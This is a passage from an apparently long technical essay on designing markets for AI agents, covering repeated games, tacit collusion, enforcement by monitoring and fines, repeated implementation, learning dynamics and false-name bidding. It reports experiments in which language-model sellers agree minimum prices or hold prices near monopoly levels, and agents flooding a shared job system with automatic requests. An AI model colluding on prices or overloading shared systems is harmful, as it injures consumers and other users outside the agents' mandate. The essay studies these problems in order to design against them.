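20 + 20δ + 20δ² + … = 20/(1 − δ)

which is at least 60 if δ is at least 2/3. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, derive the general condition for n sellers:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Above it, the sellers can sustain any price from cost up to the monopoly price, so a market with one equilibrium price in a single round has many when the round is repeated. The *folk theorem* generalises this result. If players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for practically every combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than the least the others could force it to accept.

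Agents easily meet the threshold when they act frequently. If δ reflects only the interest rate, eight sellers can sustain the monopoly price as long as interest is below about 14% per round. If agents change their prices every hour and interest is 5% a year, the rate is about 0.0006% per round, and by the same formula 175,000 sellers could collude. Discounting would not prevent collusion among that many sellers, but other problems would, such as the difficulty of settling on a price.

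The argument needs an open-ended future. If everyone knows which round is the last, no seller keeps the price high in that round. A seller then has nothing to lose by undercutting in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Even the checking service loses its guarantee under repeated play. The conditional promises make joining dominant in any single week. But if the three agents meet every week indefinitely, there is also an equilibrium in which they all join only every second week. An agent that joins in an off week gains a cent, but the others then stay out for good, and it loses about 1 a week. Agents may never fall into this pattern, since they would all be better off joining every week, but the designer's proof no longer rules it out.

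Ivaldi and colleagues point out that theory does little to predict which of these equilibria a particular industry will reach. The best way to learn which ones AI agents reach is to watch them set prices.

### What language models do with prices

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games among three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs, each told to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Those without one matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. The agreed minimum prices are clearer evidence of collusion than the matching, since sellers that compete down to cost also charge the same price.

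In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) measured how high prices go when sellers can't communicate. Four sellers with slightly different products competed for 200 rounds, each using a cheap model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek with reasoning set to the minimum. The sellers saw everyone's last 20 prices and knew that the game had no fixed end. Cost was 1, the equilibrium price for a single round was 1.33, and the monopoly price was 2.05. In the table, 0% is the single-round equilibrium profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

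| Sellers | Average price | Profit on this scale |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers made little profit because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left. Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. Profits averaged 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The market with one of each model, however, was much more competitive.

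In theory, the threat of a price war was enough to keep these sellers' prices high. Under Lee's demand formula, a seller whose three rivals charge the monopoly price can raise its profit from 0.20 to at most 0.36 by undercutting them, but would earn only 0.08 a round once they all return to competing. Staying at the monopoly price is therefore worthwhile if δ is at least 0.56. The threshold is lower than the 0.75 for four sellers of identical products because some customers stay with a more expensive seller.

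But the agents rarely carried out the threat this calculation depends on. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut a Claude seller, that seller lowered its price in the next round only 18% of the time. Gemini sellers did so 22% of the time. Undercutting was also profitable. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged 6 cents less than the Gemini sellers and reached 87% on the profit scale, compared with 59% for Gemini.

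Opening prices explain these results better. Every Gemini seller started at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, and both models adjusted their prices for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, while the agents called this stable cooperation. A designer therefore can't infer from the folk theorem that adding sellers or shortening the game would lower such prices. Stronger models might notice that undercutting is profitable, or they might learn to punish it.

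The way an owner sets up an agent also affects its prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where sellers offer an identical product and the cheapest wins all the customers. Agents kept prices high against each other when they saw the full price history, including rivals' prices, and chose one price each round. They moved towards the competitive price when they saw only summaries of their own profits and chose a probability distribution over prices every 25 rounds.

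These two set-ups differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered most. A platform could publish fewer past prices, but it usually can't stop owners from collecting them. Bichler and colleagues also found that most conventional learning algorithms ended up with prices near cost, though many needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. Replacing such algorithms with language models could therefore raise prices even if the market's rules stay the same.

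### Forbidding collusion and fining it

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared enforced penalties for collusion with simply telling the agents not to collude. Two firms each decided how much of two goods to produce, and collusion meant dividing the market so that each firm specialised in one good. The researchers ran 90 markets under each set of rules, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs.

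| Rules | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 71% |
| Ban written in the prompt | 44% | 69% |
| Monitoring, warnings and fines | 6% | 24% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and markets with two GPT-5 Mini firms divided the goods more sharply with the ban than without it. Under the enforced rules, software checked the public record of output for suspicious patterns. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend it. Every firm could read the rules in advance.

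As with the deposits described earlier, the chance of punishment times its size must at least equal the gain from colluding. If collusion raises a firm's profit from 1,000 to 1,200 a round, a 35% fine is 420, so the software has to impose it in about half of the rounds. In theory, no firm would ever pay a fine that large. In the experiment, 81 of the 90 markets drew at least one warning, fine or suspension, and the firms received 427 fines in total. Regular use of the penalties reduced collusion, which is useful but falls well short of a guarantee that every equilibrium is competitive.

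The choice of measures also biases the results somewhat towards the enforced rules. The software monitored how concentrated each market was and how much each firm specialised, and the researchers graded collusion with the same two measures. Two firms that shared both markets evenly and jointly cut their output would get a good grade while overcharging customers. Total profits did fall by 16% compared with no rules, but part of that drop came from the fines.

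### Letting each participant insist on the target

Lee and Sabourian (2010), in *Efficient Repeated Implementation*, ask what a designer who can change the mechanism based on past play can guarantee. In their example, three agents know which of two states has occurred, and the designer wants outcome a in state 1 and outcome b in state 2. The table lists what each agent gets from outcomes a, b and c, in that order.

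| Agent | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Agent 2 | 2, 3, 0 | 1, 4, 2 |
| Agent 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 3 |

In a single round, a mechanism of Maskin's type produces the target outcome in every equilibrium. Suppose the designer repeats it and the two states are equally likely. If all three agents always report state 2, the outcome is always b. Agents 2 and 3 then get an average payoff of 3.5 instead of the 3 they would get by reporting honestly, and agent 1 gets 0 instead of 2.

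Agent 1 can't stop this, because the mechanism lets a lone dissenter change the outcome only to one that the dissenter would not prefer if the others' reports were true. Agent 3 could gain 1 by dissenting when the true state is 1, because it would get c instead of b. But if the others then return to honest reports, agent 3 loses 0.5 in every later round, so it does not dissent if its δ is at least 2/3.

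Lee and Sabourian prevent this by giving every agent a way out. In each round, each agent reports the state and names a whole number. The designer chooses the target outcome for the state that all agents, or all but one, report. The numbers affect only later rounds:

- If everyone names zero, the agents play the same mechanism again.
- If exactly one agent names a positive number, the designer stops asking for reports and follows a fixed schedule that gives this agent exactly its target payoff on average.
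- If several agents name positive numbers, the one with the highest number chooses the outcome in every later round.

Agent 1's schedule lets it choose the outcome in some rounds and imposes b in the rest. When agent 1 can choose, it always picks a, which is worth 3.5 to it on average, while b is worth 0. Its target payoff is 2, so the schedule should let it choose in about 57% of rounds.

In equilibrium, every agent now expects at least its target payoff from the next round on, because an agent expecting less would name a positive number and take its schedule instead. No agent names a positive number in equilibrium, because some other agent could then gain by naming a higher one and taking control. So the agents keep playing the original mechanism, and each gets at least its target payoff. If the target is *efficient*, meaning that no agent can get more without another getting less, each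 gets exactly that payoff. In the example, agents 2 and 3 could gain only at agent 1's expense, and agent 1 can now name a positive number rather than accept less than its target.

The theorem applies to three or more agents with δ above 1/2. It also requires that the agents disagree about the best outcome in at least one state, and that for each agent some fixed outcome is no better on average than the target. If the target is efficient and no other rule gives the same payoffs, every equilibrium produces the target from round 2 onwards, even if the target does not satisfy Maskin's monotonicity.

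Round 1 is an exception because agents had no earlier round in which to object. The designer can cover it with a one-round mechanism if the target meets Maskin's conditions. With two agents, she also needs an outcome that discourages lying when their reports conflict.

*Complexity and Repeated Implementation* (Lee and Sabourian, 2015) replaces the contest to name the highest number with simple two-stage mechanisms that have finitely many choices. With minor qualifications, every subgame-perfect equilibrium without randomisation achieves the target. Equilibria with randomisation can remain, but all the agents do worse in them. These equilibria disappear if agents prefer the simpler of two strategies with equal payoffs, where "simpler" means doing the same thing after every history. The Claude and Gemini sellers in Lee's markets settled into fixed behaviour, but the GPT sellers never did, so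 a designer would need to test each model for this preference.

### Objecting before the lie begins

The theorem above does not cover contracts that end on a known date, as many do. Mezzetti and Renou (2017), in *Repeated Nash implementation*, give a condition called *dynamic monotonicity* that is necessary and almost sufficient for repeated implementation, with any number of rounds and any degree of patience. With one round it is the same as Maskin's condition, and with any larger finite number of rounds it is easier to satisfy.

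A two-round example shows why more rounds can help. In each round, a seller has one item, which is equally likely to be worth 10 or 14 to the buyer. Both know the value, and the designer wants the price to equal it. In the second round, they each report the value and trade only if the reports match. They might always report 10, since a seller that contradicts the buyer loses the sale.

The designer therefore lets the seller object in the first round, in return for a guaranteed price of 11 in the second. A seller that expects the buyer to insist on 10 takes the offer. One that expects honest reports declines, because it expects an average price of 12. The offer removes the bad equilibrium and keeps the good one. No one-round mechanism can do this, because the objection has to come before the lie. The complete mechanism also relies on the buyer disliking risk, which may not hold for an agent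 that maximises expected profit.

Checking dynamic monotonicity directly means considering lies that continue over any number of rounds. For open-ended games, *Repeated Implementation* (Āzacis and Vida, 2019) replaces this check with two simpler tests. First, for every joint lie that lasts a single round, some agent must want to object. Second, a related repeated game, whose payoffs a computer can approximate, must have only one efficient equilibrium payoff, equal to the target. If there are at least three agents and the designer can randomise, passing both tests is sufficient as well as necessary for repeated implementation.

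### Would agents use the way out?

These results assume that an agent objects as soon as it expects less than its target payoff, so it must know that payoff and notice when it is likely to get less. Lee's Gemini sellers could see DeepSeek charging less in every round but usually did nothing. Lee and Sabourian's mechanism would not protect an agent that fails to object, because the other agents would have no objection to worry about. A designer could have the software object automatically when an agent's payoff falls too low, but in many markets only the agent's owner knows what an outcome is worth.

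The designer also has to know how likely each state is. She built agent 1's schedule assuming the states are equally likely. If state 1 occurs 70% of the time, the schedule is worth about 2.1 to agent 1, while honest play would give it 2.8, so the other agents can push its payoff well below its target before it objects. Agent 2 would get 2.6 from honest play but at least 2.76 from its own schedule, so it objects even though nobody has lied. Such errors are hard to avoid if market conditions drift.

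The patience requirement is easy to meet when rounds are short, but the commitment requirement is much harder. After one objection, the designer has to follow a fixed schedule forever, and after several, she has to let one agent choose every outcome. A platform would be tempted to restart the market instead. An automatic contract could prevent that, but then mistakes would have permanent effects too. If ten agents each name a positive number by mistake once in a thousand rounds, the original mechanism lasts about 100 rounds on average, or roughly four days in an hourly market.

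The theorem also assumes that the same agents take part forever. If an agent's owner may withdraw it next month, a guaranteed future payoff means little to that agent.

### When the victims are outside the mechanism

Efficiency in these theorems depends only on the participants' payoffs. Suppose several sellers take part in a mechanism that sets a common price. Their shared cost is 1 or 2 per unit, with equal probability, and only they know which. The designer wants the price to equal the cost. If the sellers always report a cost of 2, they earn a profit of 1 per unit when the cost is actually 1, instead of no profit. All the sellers gain at the expense of consumers, who can't send messages in the mechanism or opt out of it.

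Lee and Sabourian prove that no mechanism can fix this if the agents are patient enough, even one that depends on past play. If some alternative built from the target's own outcomes gives every participant more, the participants always have an equilibrium that achieves it. Rewarding a seller who reports the cartel would not solve the problem, because the designer cannot tell from the sellers' cost reports whether they are lying or their cost really is 2. A reward large enough to outweigh a share of all future cartel profits would also tempt an honest seller to make a false accusation.

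The result doesn't apply if the cost is fixed and known, because the designer can then set the price herself. It is also weaker if she can check costs. Frequent audits might help, although Lee and Sabourian show that a small chance of learning the true state afterwards does not. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' software benefited from known costs, which the researchers used to calculate the competitive outcome and set the software's thresholds.

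Another remedy is to include a consumer representative in every round of the mechanism. Charging 2 when the cost is 1 would then no longer benefit all the participants, and the representative could insist on the target payoff. It would need to know the sellers' costs, though, and to stay in the market, because a shopper's agent that buys one pair of shoes and leaves has little reason to object on behalf of later customers.

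A third possibility is to limit how long the agents interact, for example by having a platform license sellers' agents for a set period. Mezzetti and Renou show that the target need not be efficient for the participants if the number of rounds is finite or the agents are impatient, and in one of their examples this lets a designer deter collusion within a team. But if the same agents expect to meet again under the next licence, their interaction does not end with the first. An end date also removes only the threat of future punishment, and Lee's agents kept prices high even though they seldom carried out such punishment.

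## Does the guarantee hold when the population of agents keeps changing?

The agents on a platform rarely stay the same for long. Some learn as they play, owners update or replace others, and new ones join, sometimes several for the same owner. Most of the guarantees so far cover a fixed group of agents that already play the equilibrium.

Guarantees are most reliable in a changing population when they depend on a strictly dominant strategy, because an agent can learn it from its own payoffs and a newcomer doesn't need to know what the others usually do. If a guarantee depends on a long chain of deleted strategies, agents can take so long to learn it that the population changes first. Even a dominant strategy gives little protection if one owner can pose as several.

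### Learning a dominant strategy

Under the conditional promises in the checking service, joining beats staying out by at least 0.01 whatever the others do. Each time an agent stays out, it therefore adds at least 0.01 to its regret. A no-regret learner's average regret must fall towards zero, so the share of rounds in which it stays out must fall towards zero too. The same argument applies to any strictly dominant strategy.

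How fast this happens depends on the margin, m. Many learning methods bring average regret down to roughly 1/√T after T rounds. An agent with that much regret can fail to play a dominant strategy in at most 1/(m√T) of the rounds.

| Margin | Rounds until the agent must have joined at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 400 |

A learner may therefore not notice the extra cent that the designer's proof relies on. If the designer promises 4.50 to a lone member and 1.50 to each member of a pair, that margin rises to 0.50, and she still pays nothing once everyone joins.

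### Learning a chain of deletions

No-regret learning guarantees much less when no strategy is dominant. Suppose two agents exchange files, and each chooses format X or Y and whether to send a plain or padded file. Each agent gets a payoff of 3 if the formats match, and padding reduces the sender's payoff by 1. Padding is strictly dominated because sending a plain file in the same format always gives the sender a payoff that is higher by 1.

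Suppose both agents send padded X in half of the rounds and padded Y in the other half, always matching each other. Each earns 2 per round. An agent that had always sent plain X would have earned 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.5, so neither agent has any regret. This is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no agent would have done better by playing one fixed action throughout. The payoffs come from *Coarse correlated equilibrium is too lax* (2024), which adapts a game by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012). They also describe a game in which iterated strict dominance leaves a single outcome, but agents can play the deleted strategies two-thirds of the time without regret.

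Many learners avoid this trap. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a large class of them reach the unique equilibrium of any two-player game that strict deletion solves. Learners in this class choose only actions they regret not having played more. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) notes that "mean-based" learners, which favour the actions with the best record so far, play dominated strategies in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

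But reaching the equilibrium can take an extremely long time. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2021) shows this with a simple game. Agents A and B each pick a level from 1 to K. A earns its level if that is at most one above B's, and B earns its level if that is no higher than A's. An agent that exceeds its limit loses c. Level 1 is dominated for A. Once it is deleted, level 1 is dominated for B, then level 2 for A, and so on. After 2K − 2 deletions both agents are at level K, the best outcome for each.

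A learner climbs this ladder slowly because each level gives a high payoff until the other agent moves up. By then the level has a high accumulated score, and outweighing it takes a number of bad rounds proportional to the number already played, so each deletion multiplies the time needed. For a broad family of standard learners, and with c at least 3K², there is at least a 25% chance that one agent gives level K zero probability for the first 3^(K−2) rounds. With 26 levels, which require 50 deletions, that is about 280 billion rounds, or almost 9,000 years at one round a second. An Abreu–Matsushima mechanism with 50 parts also needs 50 deletions, but this result doesn't show that it would be equally slow.

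The three researchers also built a learner that gradually forgets. In round t, it weights a payoff from round s by (s/t)^β, so with β = 10 a payoff from halfway through the history counts about a thousandth as much as the latest one. If every agent uses this method, the number of rounds grows only polynomially, but a designer can't normally choose the owners' algorithms.

### When the incentive fades

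Weakly dominant strategies are even harder to learn. *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Cabrales and Ponti, 2000) studies a mechanism by Sjöström that needs only two rounds of deletion. Each agent reports its own preferences and those of two neighbours. An agent gets nothing if its report about a neighbour differs from that neighbour's own report. Its report about itself affects its outcome only if the other agents' reports contradict one another completely, and in that case the truth is best. Reporting its own preferences truthfully is therefore weakly dominant, and once every agent does so, reporting its neighbours' preferences truthfully is strictly best.

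Agents quickly learn to match their neighbours' reports, because they lose everything if the reports don't match. Complete contradictions then become rare, which removes the reason to be honest about oneself. Suppose honesty gains an agent 1 when there is a complete contradiction, and the chance of a contradiction is 10% in the first round and halves every round after that. The expected gain from honesty over all rounds is only 0.2. If a strategy's odds grow exponentially with its accumulated gain, as in a common learning rule, an agent that starts honest 20% of the time ends up honest 23% of the time.

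Cabrales and Ponti prove that any smooth process in which strategies with higher payoffs grow faster can end at a wrong equilibrium. Agents reliably reach the honest equilibrium if they instead move towards the best reply, however small its advantage, and if every message has some chance of being sent at the start. Bernergård and Mohlin (2019), in *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies*, give conditions under which the smooth processes do remove such strategies, and apply them to price competition between two firms and to first-price auctions. A designer who relies on weak dominance therefore has to check whether these processes remove the dominated strategies in her own mechanism.

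### Mechanisms built for agents that adjust

Under Maskin's fuel mechanism, agents who adjust in a simple way still reach the target after conditions change. Suppose Alice and Bob change their choices one at a time, each moving only to get a fuel they like better. In state 1 they settle on Top and Left, which gives oil. When the state changes, Alice moves to Bottom to get nuclear, and Bob then moves to Right, which gives gas, the new target. They reach the target from any starting point in at most three moves, but the authority may have to buy nuclear on the way, even though it isn't the target in either state.

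Cabrales and Serrano (2011), in *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics*, show which target rules a designer can implement when agents only switch to replies that are at least as good for them. The rule must satisfy *quasimonotonicity*, a small variation on Maskin's condition. It requires that a target outcome in one state remain a target in another if everything each agent ranked strictly below it is still strictly below it. With at least three agents, quasimonotonicity is sufficient if each agent also always ranks some outcome below the target.

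In their mechanism, if all agents report the same state, the designer carries out the target for that state. If only one agent disagrees, it gets an outcome that it would prefer only if the others are lying. When several agents disagree, an agent is no worse off telling the truth, so reports can drift towards the truth. Once everyone is honest, an agent that deviates alone is strictly worse off. In a laboratory experiment with a similar mechanism, people reached the target 80% of the time.

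In *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, the economist William Sandholm studies drivers whose choices slow one another down. He proposes charging each driver for the delay they cause others at the current level of traffic. Dominant strategies can't solve this problem because if one road were best for a driver whatever the others did, it would be best for every identical driver, and they would all take it.

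The same idea applies to AI agents choosing between two servers. Server A takes u/10 minutes when u jobs use it, and server B always takes 10 minutes. With 100 jobs and no charge, agents send every job to A, where each takes 10 minutes, for a total of 1,000 minutes. The best split is 50 jobs on each server, which takes a total of 750 minutes. One more job on A delays each of the u jobs there by 0.1 minutes, so if a minute is worth $1, the designer charges u/10 dollars to use A. With 80 jobs on A, the time and the charge together cost $16 per job, compared with $10 on B, so agents move jobs to B. With 20 jobs on A, the combined cost is only $4, so agents move jobs to A. They stop moving jobs when A has 50, because both servers then cost $10 per job.

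Sandholm proves that drivers who adjust their choices gradually, in any reasonable way, will reach the efficient outcome, because each profitable move also raises total welfare. The designer has to know how delays grow with use, but not how many drivers there are or how much each values the trip, so the scheme is well suited to a changing population.

Mathevet (2010), in *Supermodular mechanism design*, adds payments that give agents a reason to move in the same direction. In the leading example, two agents report how much they value a public good. Under a standard mechanism, honesty is an equilibrium, but agent 1 wants to misreport by about twice as much as agent 2 in the opposite direction, while agent 2 wants to match agent 1. If both start by overstating by 0.1, agent 1 then understates by 0.2, agent 2 copies it, agent 1 overstates by 0.4, and the reports never settle.

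Mathevet's extra payment rewards an agent for a high report when the other agent's report is above average and charges it for a high report when the other's is below average. The payment averages zero if the other agent is honest, so honesty is still an equilibrium. If agent 1's payment has strength ρ, agent 1 wants to exaggerate by about ρ − 2 times agent 2's exaggeration. With ρ = 2.5, every error halves as it passes from one agent to the other and back. With ρ = 4, errors double, and the agents can settle on a second equilibrium in which both overstate. The designer therefore wants payments just strong enough to align the agents.

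Games where agents want to move together are called *supermodular*. In these games, a wide range of learning processes end up between the highest and the lowest equilibrium, so if there is only one equilibrium, they all reach it. Mathevet cites experiments by Healy on five public-goods mechanisms, where people learned to play the equilibrium only under the supermodular ones.

### Paying learners to change course

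A designer who inherits a market stuck in a bad equilibrium may be unable to rebuild the market. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2026), Zhang, Farina and colleagues ask whether she can move the agents to a better equilibrium by paying them after each round. They assume only that the agents are no-regret learners.

No fixed total budget is enough. The proof uses two agents that can match on A or on B when the designer wants B. The agents play A whenever it is an equilibrium under her offers. To stop A from being an equilibrium, she has to offer a substantial sum, and the agents then make choices that earn them more than 0.5 in total. With a budget of 100, she can afford fewer than 200 such rounds. The agents play A in every round after that, and they lose so little in the rounds when A isn't an equilibrium that they still count as no-regret learners.

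She can succeed if the total may keep growing while the average payment per round falls to zero. Her offer has two parts, on a scale where ordinary payoffs run from 0 to 1:

- An agent gets a small bonus α whenever it plays its part in the target equilibrium.
- If another agent departs from the target, each agent that stuck to it gets an extra 1 as compensation.

The target action is then better by at least α whatever the others do. Agents can therefore depart from it in only a small share of rounds, at most proportional to their average regret divided by α. The designer pays α every round plus compensation in those few rounds. A smaller bonus saves money on the first part but slows learning and raises the second, and the best compromise sets α in proportion to the square root of the average regret. For two agents whose total regret is √T, the paper's bound gives these payments:

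| Rounds | Average payment to an agent, at most | Total payment to an agent, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 5,700 |
| 1 million | 0.18 | 180,000 |
| 100 million | 0.06 | 5.7 million |

The compensation works like the promises in k-implementation, but learners have to be paid while they are still making mistakes.

Steering is harder when agents move in sequence and the designer sees only the moves they make, not what they would have done in situations that didn't arise. To make the target attractive without paying for it in equilibrium, she may have to offer rewards in situations that rarely occur. The rarer the situation, the larger the reward must be, so no fixed limit on payments per round works for every such game. Zhang and colleagues show that steering is still possible if the limit can rise slowly.

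Turnover limits how far the average can fall. If owners replace their agents every 10,000 rounds and the new ones start from scratch, the average never improves on the first row of the table. An update that keeps what the old agent learned avoids this problem, but it may also keep bad habits. New agents can also learn these from the others, as Cahyono found with collusion.

### Newcomers, leavers and conventions

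Economists describe steady turnover with *overlapping generations*, in which some agents have just arrived while others are about to leave. This turnover leaves a gap in the protection that Lee and Sabourian give agents in repeated mechanisms. An agent that expects less than its target payoff can object, but the objection affects only later rounds, so a newcomer has no protection in its first round. If three agents are present at a time, each stays for 30 rounds, and arrivals are evenly spaced, one round in ten includes an unprotected newcomer. A newcomer may also inherit a permanent schedule that the designer fitted to a different agent.

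Departures can help the designer. In Lee and Sabourian's example, agent 3 goes along with false reports because by dissenting it would gain 1 now but lose 0.5 in every later round. An agent with at most one more round to play gains by dissenting. But if its owner is about to replace it with a successor, the owner still bears the later losses and may tell the agent not to dissent.

Newcomers can also overturn a convention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language-model agents meet in pairs and choose a name from a list, and rewarded them for matching. Each agent saw only its own recent history, yet the population settled on a shared name. The researchers then added agents that always used the same alternative name. Once there were enough of them, the rest switched to it too. The number required depended on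 the model and on the established name.

The earlier example of linked platforms, where matching formats matters most but the new format is slightly better, helps explain why the number varies. Suppose a large population uses the old format, and each agent chooses the best reply to its last five partners, which is the new format if at least two of them used it. A few agents meet two committed users of the new format and switch, which makes other agents more likely to meet users of the new format and switch too. In this model, a committed minority of about 3% is enough to convert the whole population. Converting it back takes a committed minority of about 40% using the old format, because an agent returns to that format only if at least four of its last five partners used it.

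A provider that updates a popular model could create such a minority overnight. Before the platforms were linked, the new format was strictly dominant, so no minority could have given the other agents a reason to abandon it.

### Many agents, one decision

Anthropic found that agents built on the same model often make the same choice even when they have endless alternatives. When 30 of them started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Another group, sharing a system that could handle a limited number of jobs, flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

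Such behaviour can defeat a mechanism that works well when agents adjust gradually. With 80 jobs on server A, the congestion charge makes B cheaper. If all 100 agents choose B at once, each job there takes 10 minutes. A is now empty and has no charge, so they all choose A next. Each job again takes 10 minutes, as it did without the charge, but now also costs $10.

The platform can prevent this by letting only a random tenth of the agents reconsider in each round, so that identical agents act at different times. The number on A then falls from 80 to about 72, 65, 58 and 52 over the next four rounds, and afterwards stays between roughly 47 and 53.

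Shared errors are harder to fix. Suppose three reviewers each miss a fault 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If they all reach the same verdict 60% of the time and judge independently otherwise, they all miss it about 6% of the time, about 60 times as often. Adding more reviewers of the same kind can't bring the rate below 6%.

Similarity among agents can sometimes help a guarantee. In the earlier example of an Abreu–Matsushima mechanism with ten agents and 50 parts, independent mistakes trigger a fine in 39% of runs. If all ten agents make exactly the same mistakes, that share falls to about 5%, so the fines deter lying more reliably, but every mistake is then made by all ten at once. A designer therefore needs to know how errors are related as well as how common they are. Anthropic expects agents in real markets to vary more than those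 in its experiments, because they will have different histories and often different models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would.

### One owner under several names

New identities cause a different problem, because they may belong to existing participants. Suppose a platform sells two items with the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule*, which extends the second-price auction to several items. The rule gives the items to the bidders whose combined bids are highest, and charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose, according to their bids, because that winner took part. Bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy for a bidder with only one identity.

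A rival bids 10 for the two items together and nothing for either alone. Another owner values the pair at 9. If this owner bids truthfully, it loses and the rival pays 9. If it instead enters as two bidders, each offering 10 for a different item, their combined bid of 20 beats the rival's 10.

The first bidder pays the amount by which its presence lowers the others' total value. Without it, the best total for the others is 10, either from the rival or from the second bidder. With it, the second bidder's item still counts for 10, so the others lose nothing and the first bidder pays nothing. The same is true of the second bidder.

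| | Owner gains | Rival gains | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner bids 9 truthfully | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Owner enters as two bidders | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike a bidding ring, this scheme requires no trust between the two bidders, because one owner controls both. But the owner can lose money. If the rival bid 18, each false bidder would pay 8, and the owner would pay 16 for a pair worth 9. This happens whenever the rival's bid is between 14.5 and 20, so an agent that can predict rival bids has an advantage.

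The designer can't detect the trick from the bids. Two separate owners who each valued one item at 10 would make the same offers, and they should get the items. She could sell the items only as a pair, but that would waste half the value when the two owners are real.

False names also weaken mechanisms that rely on counting agents. If one owner controls two of three participants, that owner can make the honest participant look like the lone dissenter. Eliaz's mechanism for a hundred participants tolerates 48 faulty ones, so it does not protect against an owner with 49 identities.

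To restore these guarantees, an identity system would have to limit each owner to one identity per mechanism, counting any held through subsidiaries or people paid to lend their names. It would also have to stop owners from dropping a punished identity and returning with a clean record. The platform doesn't need to know who the owner is, only to verify that the owner hasn't already registered.

Charging for identities is a weaker substitute. In the auction above, the fee for a second name would have to exceed 9 per use, and the same fee would keep out honest bidders who expected to gain less. A refundable deposit is a weak deterrent because tying up $1,000 for a day at 5% annual interest costs only 14 cents.

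To tell which agents are likely to fail together, the platform would need to know which model and version each agent runs, even if it had a perfect register of owners. It would also need to update its record whenever a provider changes a model or version.

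## Can a designer limit the harm of every equilibrium without making it unique?

Most of the guarantees so far are for one exact outcome, and small changes can break them. A designer who would settle for a reasonably good outcome can leave the bad equilibria in place and try to prove that even the worst one is not very bad.

This works well in many auctions, and the proofs also cover agents that are still learning. It fails for the checking service. Without bonuses, it is an equilibrium for nobody to join, and that equilibrium produces none of the possible surplus of 6. In such cases the designer can argue that real agents would never settle on the bad equilibrium, or run the market with test agents to see which outcome they reach. Both approaches depend heavily on how the agents behave.

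### How bad the worst equilibrium can be

The *price of anarchy* is the total welfare in the worst equilibrium as a share of the highest possible total. Welfare here includes the seller's revenue, so payments do not change it.

Suppose a seller offers servers A and B at the same time in separate second-price auctions. Two agents each need one server and would gain nothing from a second.

| | Value of server A | Value of server B |
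|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 20 |

The best allocation gives each agent its favourite server, for a total value of 40. Suppose agent 1 bids 10 for B and nothing for A, while agent 2 bids 10 for A and nothing for B. Each wins its less preferred server for free and gains 10. If agent 1 outbid agent 2 for A, it would pay 10 for something worth 20 and still gain only 10. Neither agent has a reason to switch, so this is an equilibrium, with a total value of 20.

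Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives a general method for proving that no equilibrium is worse than some fixed share of the best outcome. Let W(s) be the welfare of outcome s, Πᵢ agent i's payoff, and s* the best outcome. A game is *(λ, μ)-smooth* if, for every outcome s,

Σᵢ Πᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λW(s*) − μW(s)

The left side is the sum of the payoffs each agent would get if it alone switched to its part of the best outcome. In the bad equilibrium above, each agent would get 10 by switching, for a total of 20. If λ and μ are both 1, the right side is 40 − 20 = 20, so the condition holds with equality.

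Now suppose s is an equilibrium. No agent gains by switching to its part of s*, and the agents' payoffs add up to no more than welfare, so

W(s) ≥ Σᵢ Πᵢ(s) ≥ Σᵢ Πᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λW(s*) − μW(s)

Moving μW(s) to the left and dividing by 1 + μ gives

W(s) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) × W(s*)

With λ = μ = 1, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best welfare. An equilibrium in the two-server example achieves exactly half, so the bound for these auctions cannot be improved.

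### Why it doesn't matter which equilibrium the agents play

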